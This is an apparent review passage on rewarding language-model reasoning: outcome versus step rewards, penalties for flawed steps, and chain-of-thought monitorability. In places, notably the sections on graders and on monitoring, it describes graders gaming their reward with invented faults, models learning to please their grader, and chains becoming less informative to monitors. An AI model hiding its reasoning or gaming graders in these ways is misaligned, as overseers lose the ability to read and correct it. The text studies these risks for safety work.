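Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether a learner needs more data if it sees only the total reward of each attempt and not the reward of each step. They assume that the total is the sum of the step rewards. The learner then looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. The error in its estimate of how well a new way of acting will perform is at most about

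*H*^1.5 × √(*C* × log(*N*/δ) / *n*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of attempts observed, *N* the number of step-reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new way of acting can reach a given situation and action than the data do. If *C* stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many attempts. That is a lot, but far less than the exponential growth that earlier analyses suggested. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that answer feedback is not fundamentally harder to learn from than step feedback.

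The result applies less well to chains of thought than to problems such as mazes, where two routes can meet in the same place and data about one help with the other. In a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far, so two chains that differ never reach the same situation. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that *C* then becomes about as large as the corresponding measure for whole attempts, which can grow exponentially with length.

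The assumption about sums matters even more for inert errors. If the total reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a false step that doesn't affect the answer doesn't affect the total either, so no amount of data about answers can teach the model to avoid it. The theorem is about how efficiently a model can learn to get right answers, so it doesn't show that answer feedback is enough for someone who also wants true steps.

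In a second theorem, on step rewards estimated from rollouts, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leaves the best way of acting unchanged, whichever model produced the rollouts. Rewarding each step by its success rate can change which way of acting is best. Suppose a model can either estimate an answer, which is right 80% of the time whatever it does next, or derive it. The rollout model completes the derivation only 30% of the time, but a better model could always complete it. If the rollout model chooses each route half the time, its chance of success at the start is 55%.

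| Route | Sum of success rates over two steps | Sum of advantages over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Derive, completed correctly | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 | −0.25 + 0.70 = 0.45 |

The estimate has the higher success rate, although the derivation is better for a model that can complete it. Comparing the steps by advantage instead ranks the derivation higher. Penalising steps with a negative advantage therefore need not lower the accuracy a model can eventually reach. The theorem does not guarantee this for an additional penalty on every false step.

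### Which flaws should a penalty target?

The definition of a flawed positive covers any invalid step, so it groups guesses and broken arguments with harmless slips. The examples that Ding and colleagues analyse by hand all contain serious errors. In one, a model had to find a set of whole numbers and add them up. It used a wrong formula, couldn't make the numbers fit and settled on 1 to 10, which add up to 55. The right set is 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which also adds up to 55. In another, a model found that 5 did not solve its faulty equation but still gave 5 as its answer, which was correct.

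Most flawed positives may be less serious. Only two of the 24 in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues had a broken argument. The benefit of FAPO could come entirely from discouraging guesses, in which case penalising harmless slips would add nothing, or it could come from teaching the model to be careful everywhere. Ding and colleagues suggest that a right answer that depends on long self-correction can also count as a kind of flawed positive, and their model's solutions became shorter over time. The experiment cannot separate these effects because every flagged solution received the same penalty.

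None of the training experiments described here compares an outcome reward, a penalty for all errors and a penalty for load-bearing errors alone. The comparison by Uesato and colleagues also has three versions, but they differ in who or what supplied the feedback, not in which errors count. An experiment on the question would train copies of one model on the same problems and change only the reward for right answers:

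| Solution | Outcome reward | Penalty for all errors | Penalty for load-bearing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 pens, "yes" | Full | Full | Full |
| 34 pens, "yes" | Full | Reduced | Full |
| 24 pens, corrected to 36, "yes" | Full | Reduced | Reduced |
| Right eigenvalue count from a false symmetry | Full | Reduced | Full, if correcting the symmetry would not change the chance of a right count |

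The last two rows show that load-bearing errors are not the same as serious ones. Penalising only load-bearing errors would penalise a model for a dangerous slip that it repaired, and could leave an invalid argument unpenalised. The experiment should therefore include a fourth copy, penalised only for argument-breaking errors. It should also include a fifth, penalised on randomly chosen right answers as often as the copy penalised for all errors, because the number of penalties could itself affect the results.

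Identifying the errors that affect the answer takes the most work. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 solutions, of which 500 are right and 150 of those contain one error. With 50 rollouts from each error and 50 from its correction, researchers would need 15,000 continuations, or 15 for every original solution. They could instead measure a sample of errors and train a predictor, as Li and colleagues did for influence. Someone must also write the corrections, and the predictor must stay accurate as training changes the model's errors.

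People who don't know which reward each model received should then classify the errors in its correct solutions, since a model may learn to satisfy the grader that trained it. The researchers should also measure accuracy, how many necessary steps the solutions omit, and how often the models express doubt, because von Recum and colleagues found signs that doubt helps models recover from errors. If penalising every error led to the same accuracy and equally sound arguments as penalising only the errors that break the argument, the only benefit of penalising harmless errors would be text with fewer mistakes.

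## Arguments for penalising, tolerating or leaving errors alone

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to choose a training policy partly by argument. Researchers defend four:

- *Penalise every error* that a grader can find, even when the final answer is right.
- *Penalise in proportion to effect*, so that an error costs more the more it lowers the chance of a right answer.
- *Reward only the answer* and ignore the steps.
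- *Keep training pressure off the chain*, so that people can use it to find out what the model is doing.

The last two often lead to the same reward, but they differ in what a developer may add to it. Someone who cares only about answers can add a bonus for short chains to save computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who want chains to stay informative, warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a length penalty might make a model skip important steps.

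### Penalising every error

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* argues for a strict penalty. An outcome reward gives a shortcut the same score as a derivation, so training reinforces the shortcut. The researchers studied "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to the right result without deriving it. When they made the model answer problems with such solutions without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The model may therefore have remembered some of these answers.

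Their alternative reward grades each solution against criteria written for that problem and deducts marks for logical flaws. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one correct and sound solution for 26.7% of problems after training with an outcome reward, and for 62.6% after training with the new reward. The share of problems with at least one right answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, also rose, from about 58% to 84%.

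This supports penalising unsupported arguments more than it supports penalising harmless slips. Annotators sorted 131 flaws in the reasoning behind right answers into six kinds. Only 15 were errors that did not affect the answer, such as finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |*x*|. The rest included general rules inferred from a few cases, unproven assumptions, and divisions by a quantity that might have been zero.

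A second argument is that tolerated errors become habits, so an error that is harmless on an easy question may matter on a harder one. Jia and Mu found that inserted errors propagate more often on harder tasks, which supports part of this argument. But when an error spoils the answer to a hard problem, an outcome reward already penalises it. Penalising harmless errors therefore adds most when the training problems are easier than those the model will face in use, and only if the more careful habits carry over. FAPO's gains in science and programming after training only on mathematics are consistent with such a transfer, but could have other causes.

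*PAPO (2026)* illustrates the argument about habits with a problem that involves counting the pairs of positive whole numbers that satisfy an equation. A model trained with an outcome reward rejected the valid pair (1, 2) on the ground that 1 is "not a positive integer in the context of the circle's radius". A model trained with both an outcome reward and step feedback found all four pairs. The example is weak evidence for the argument, because the mistake led to a wrong answer, which an outcome reward would also have penalised.

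The strongest reason for strictness is that students and other AI agents may act on a false step even if it did not affect the model's answer. A strict policy can still penalise minor errors less than serious ones. Shao and colleagues give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one that is fundamentally flawed.

### Graders that invent faults or punish doubt

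A strict policy does harm when the grader is wrong. Du and colleagues found that judges can hardly tell from the text which steps matter, so a grader may also penalise the kind of doubt that leads a model to correct a wrong solution.

Shao and colleagues address both problems. Their grader could earn full reward in training by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing faults that did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to check whether each alleged fault was real and justified the score. When they added this check to the grader's training, the second model's average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

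They also pay the model that writes the proofs for admitting faults. It has to assess its own proof, and its reward, if it follows the required format, is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis).

The accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's score and the grader's.

| Proof | Reward if the model assesses it correctly | Highest reward if the model calls it perfect |
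|---|---|---|
| Sound (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed (0) | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Developers can thus penalise errors strictly and still make it worthwhile for the model to admit them. The formula covers an assessment that the model writes after its proof, so it doesn't directly protect doubts midway through its reasoning.

### Room for wrong attempts

If every incorrect step is penalised, a model may stop trying approaches that could fail. Setlur and colleagues proposed scoring steps by their advantage partly because of this concern. Ding and colleagues' detailed step reward had a similar effect.

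*RLVP (2026)* gives a rule for AI agents that limits this risk. A penalty should target a specific bad action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking none. By this rule, a developer could penalise an error such as 3 × 12 = 24, but not an attempt at a geometry problem that leads nowhere.

The need for exploration doesn't excuse every false step, because a model can try a method without getting a multiplication wrong. Conjectures are harder to judge. Suppose a model asserts that two eigenvalues are equal, calculates them, and finds that they differ. If it is penalised, it might learn to calculate before it asserts anything, to put "perhaps" in front of every claim, or to stop writing its conjectures down. Only the first improves the reasoning, and the last makes the chain of thought less useful to a reader.

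Penalising errors in proportion to their effect on the answer leaves most of this exploration unpenalised, but that effect takes a lot of work to measure, and the penalty can miss a faulty argument that reaches the right answer. It also ignores how errors affect readers. As the model gets better at repairing its errors, the penalty shrinks, even if the repairs make every chain of reasoning longer.

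### Rewarding only the answer

An outcome reward doesn't need a step grader, which could misjudge a sound step and penalise it. Some of the best evidence for outcome rewards comes from their critics Shao and colleagues, who acknowledge that within a year, training on final answers took language models from poor to near-perfect results in competitions such as AIME, where only the answer counts.

The reward is still inaccurate for individual steps, because it gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Qian and colleagues had models finish their own partial solutions again, and found that many wrong attempts contained reasoning that could still lead to the right answer. Training on the outcome makes that reasoning less likely. *Save the Good Prefix (2026)* tries to avoid this by locating the first mistake in a wrong solution and not penalising the steps before it. This makes the penalty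 for a wrong answer more precise, without requiring a penalty for harmless errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

Developers also can't tell from an outcome reward how much flawed reasoning they are rewarding. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a checker sometimes accepts incorrect responses, the information available during training is, in general, not enough to detect these errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct responses. The same problem arises with flawed positives if "correct" means a right answer with a sound argument. For example, a model that solves 80% of problems soundly earns the same average reward as one that solves 60% soundly and 20% by luck. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some responses and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased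 correct responses.

Developers can also reward both the steps and the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR (2026)* compares several mixtures of the two in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Rewarding only the steps often led to chains that contradicted themselves, while rewarding only the answer led to mistakes in derivation and arithmetic. Models trained on both had fewer catastrophic errors. Such a small model is a poor guide to current systems, but the result agrees with the advice in *RLVP* to use a penalty alongside the outcome reward, not in place of it.

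### Keeping the chain informative

Korbak and colleagues defend the fourth policy on safety grounds. Today's models can carry out long sequences of dependent steps only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. On hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the chain, where people can usually understand it. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, so Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring the chain less dependable.

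They also explain why it helps not to grade the chain. Grading a model's answers can train it to make them look good, but an ungraded chain only has to help the model produce the answer. The chain may therefore reveal an intention that doesn't show in the answer. Training on a chain's appearance can make the text look better without changing the model's behaviour. Korbak and colleagues list rewards for valid reasoning steps among the kinds of training that might make chains less faithful, so their concern also applies to penalties on ordinary mistakes.

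In the eigenvalue example, the reader can see from the false claim of symmetry that the model had no valid reason for its count. A penalty helps if it leads the model to calculate the eigenvalues properly. But if the model only drops the false claim and gives the same count, the reader has less reason to suspect the count.

Korbak and colleagues don't ask for an absolute ban on supervising reasoning steps, because they think supervision might make models reason more safely. They also think developers could accept slightly less informative chains in return for a dramatic improvement in behaviour, and they warn that a firm commitment to protect chains in their current form could rule out better safety methods.

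Leaving the chain ungraded doesn't fully protect it either. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both the chain and the answer, so training on how answers look can affect the chain. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2026)* finds that a badly specified reward can also make chains less useful for oversight.

### What a chain can still tell a monitor

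*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, in practical settings, monitors that read chains do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. Jia and Mu are more sceptical, arguing that on easy tasks the model does not use its own chain, so the chain carries no signal, while on hard tasks errors propagate before a monitor can intervene. Their claim about hard tasks is too strong for many uses, because a monitor that reads the chain before an agent acts can still stop the action, even if the error has already affected the plan.

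The argument from necessity is getting weaker, however. AISI reports from its tests of new models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down its steps, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

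OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves when the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what its chain contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more capable.

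If a model can do more of a calculation without writing it down, more of its written errors will leave the answer unchanged, and strict penalties will do less to improve its answers. A chain without errors will also be weaker evidence that the model reasoned well. The hands-off policy only protects the chain from grading, so it cannot stop answers from depending less on the chain as base models improve.

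Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore propose to train chains to be informative. They sample several chains for the same question and reward a chain if it makes its own output easier to predict than the other chains do:

reward = [log *P*(output | this chain) − log(average of *P*(output | chain) over all the sampled chains)] / length of the output.

This reward does not measure truth. Suppose seven of eight chains about the pens lead to "yes" and one, with the slip to 24, leads to "no". Each chain makes its own answer 98% likely and the other answer 2% likely. The average chance of "no" is then 0.14, so the faulty chain gets a reward of log(0.98/0.14) = 1.95, while the others each get log(0.98/0.86) = 0.13. Anwar and colleagues cap the highest rewards, which would give all eight chains the same reward here. Either way, the faulty chain is not penalised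 for its error, because it shows the reader why the model answered "no".

In one test, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning chains. On hard science questions, this lowered the chains' rating for completeness and understandability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

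The rating came from a language model, but the training did not use it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2025)* proposes ratings of the same two qualities and advises developers not to train on them, because a measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target.

### Weighing a missed error against a wrong penalty

A simple rule can show when a penalty is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of flagged steps that really contain an error, *H* the expected harm that penalising a real error would prevent, and *C* the cost of penalising a sound step. A penalty does more good than harm if

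*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

*H* is the chance that the error misleads someone or makes the answer worse, multiplied by the damage when it does. If the penalty would only remove the error from the text without changing the reasoning, *H* should include only the harm to readers.

Suppose students read a mathematics tutor's working line by line, half of those who see a false step learn it, and each of those then needs 20 minutes to unlearn it. *H* is then 10 minutes. A wrong penalty makes the tutor leave out a useful explanation, which loses 2 minutes. In a hidden scratchpad, only the answer matters. If a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes, *H* is 10 minutes multiplied by the gain from correcting the error. That gain was 0.04 for the slip to 34 and 0.72 for the slip to 24, so *H* is 0.4 minutes for the first and 7.2 minutes for the second. All the times are invented.

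| Use of the chain | Error | *H* (minutes) | *C* (minutes) | Penalise if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 34 pens | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Hidden scratchpad | 34 pens | 0.4 | 2 | 83% |
| Hidden scratchpad | 24 pens | 7.2 | 2 | 22% |
| Scratchpad that a safety monitor reads | 34 pens | 0.4 | 5 | 93% |

The last row assumes that a wrong penalty also makes the chain less informative to the monitor, which raises *C*.

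In the physics study, only about one in five of the solutions with right answers that an average monitor would flag contained an error. That rate is just high enough to justify a penalty in the tutor's case, but far too low for the slip to 34 in a scratchpad. Developers can check simple arithmetic with a program instead of a monitor. Experts confirmed 90% of the flags they checked from Gull and colleagues' script, and that rate would justify a penalty in the ordinary scratchpad but not in the monitored one.

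The figure for the slip to 24 favours a penalty too much, because an outcome reward already discourages an error that usually makes the answer wrong. If the outcome reward alone prevented three quarters of the harm, *H* would fall to 1.8 minutes and the threshold would rise to 53%. The rule also adds up small average losses, so it handles a rare but very serious failure of oversight badly unless *C* includes it.

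Many AI tutors write both a scratchpad and an explanation for the student. A developer can grade the explanation strictly and leave the scratchpad ungraded, although some of the training pressure may still affect the scratchpad because the same weights produce both.

### Flagging an error for a reader

A developer can also use a grader's verdict without training on it, by flagging for a person or program any step that may be wrong. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas a penalty changes its weights and so affects what it writes about other problems. AISI describes this use of monitoring, in which a concerning sign triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review.

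A false alarm usually does less harm if the line is only flagged. If a student needs half a minute to recheck a flagged line, *C* is 0.5, and flagging is worthwhile for the tutor even when only 5% of the flags are right, provided the student rechecks the line and finds the error. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor for agents can be useful despite many false alarms if it is easy to have the model try again. But readers who repeatedly find nothing wrong may start to ignore the flags, and a student who cannot judge the line gains little from a warning.

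A flag can also later become a penalty. If developers remove flagged chains from the data for the next model, that model learns from text the grader approved. Korbak and colleagues warn of a less obvious route, in which developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over several rounds of training, this can favour models whose chains give the monitor less to find.
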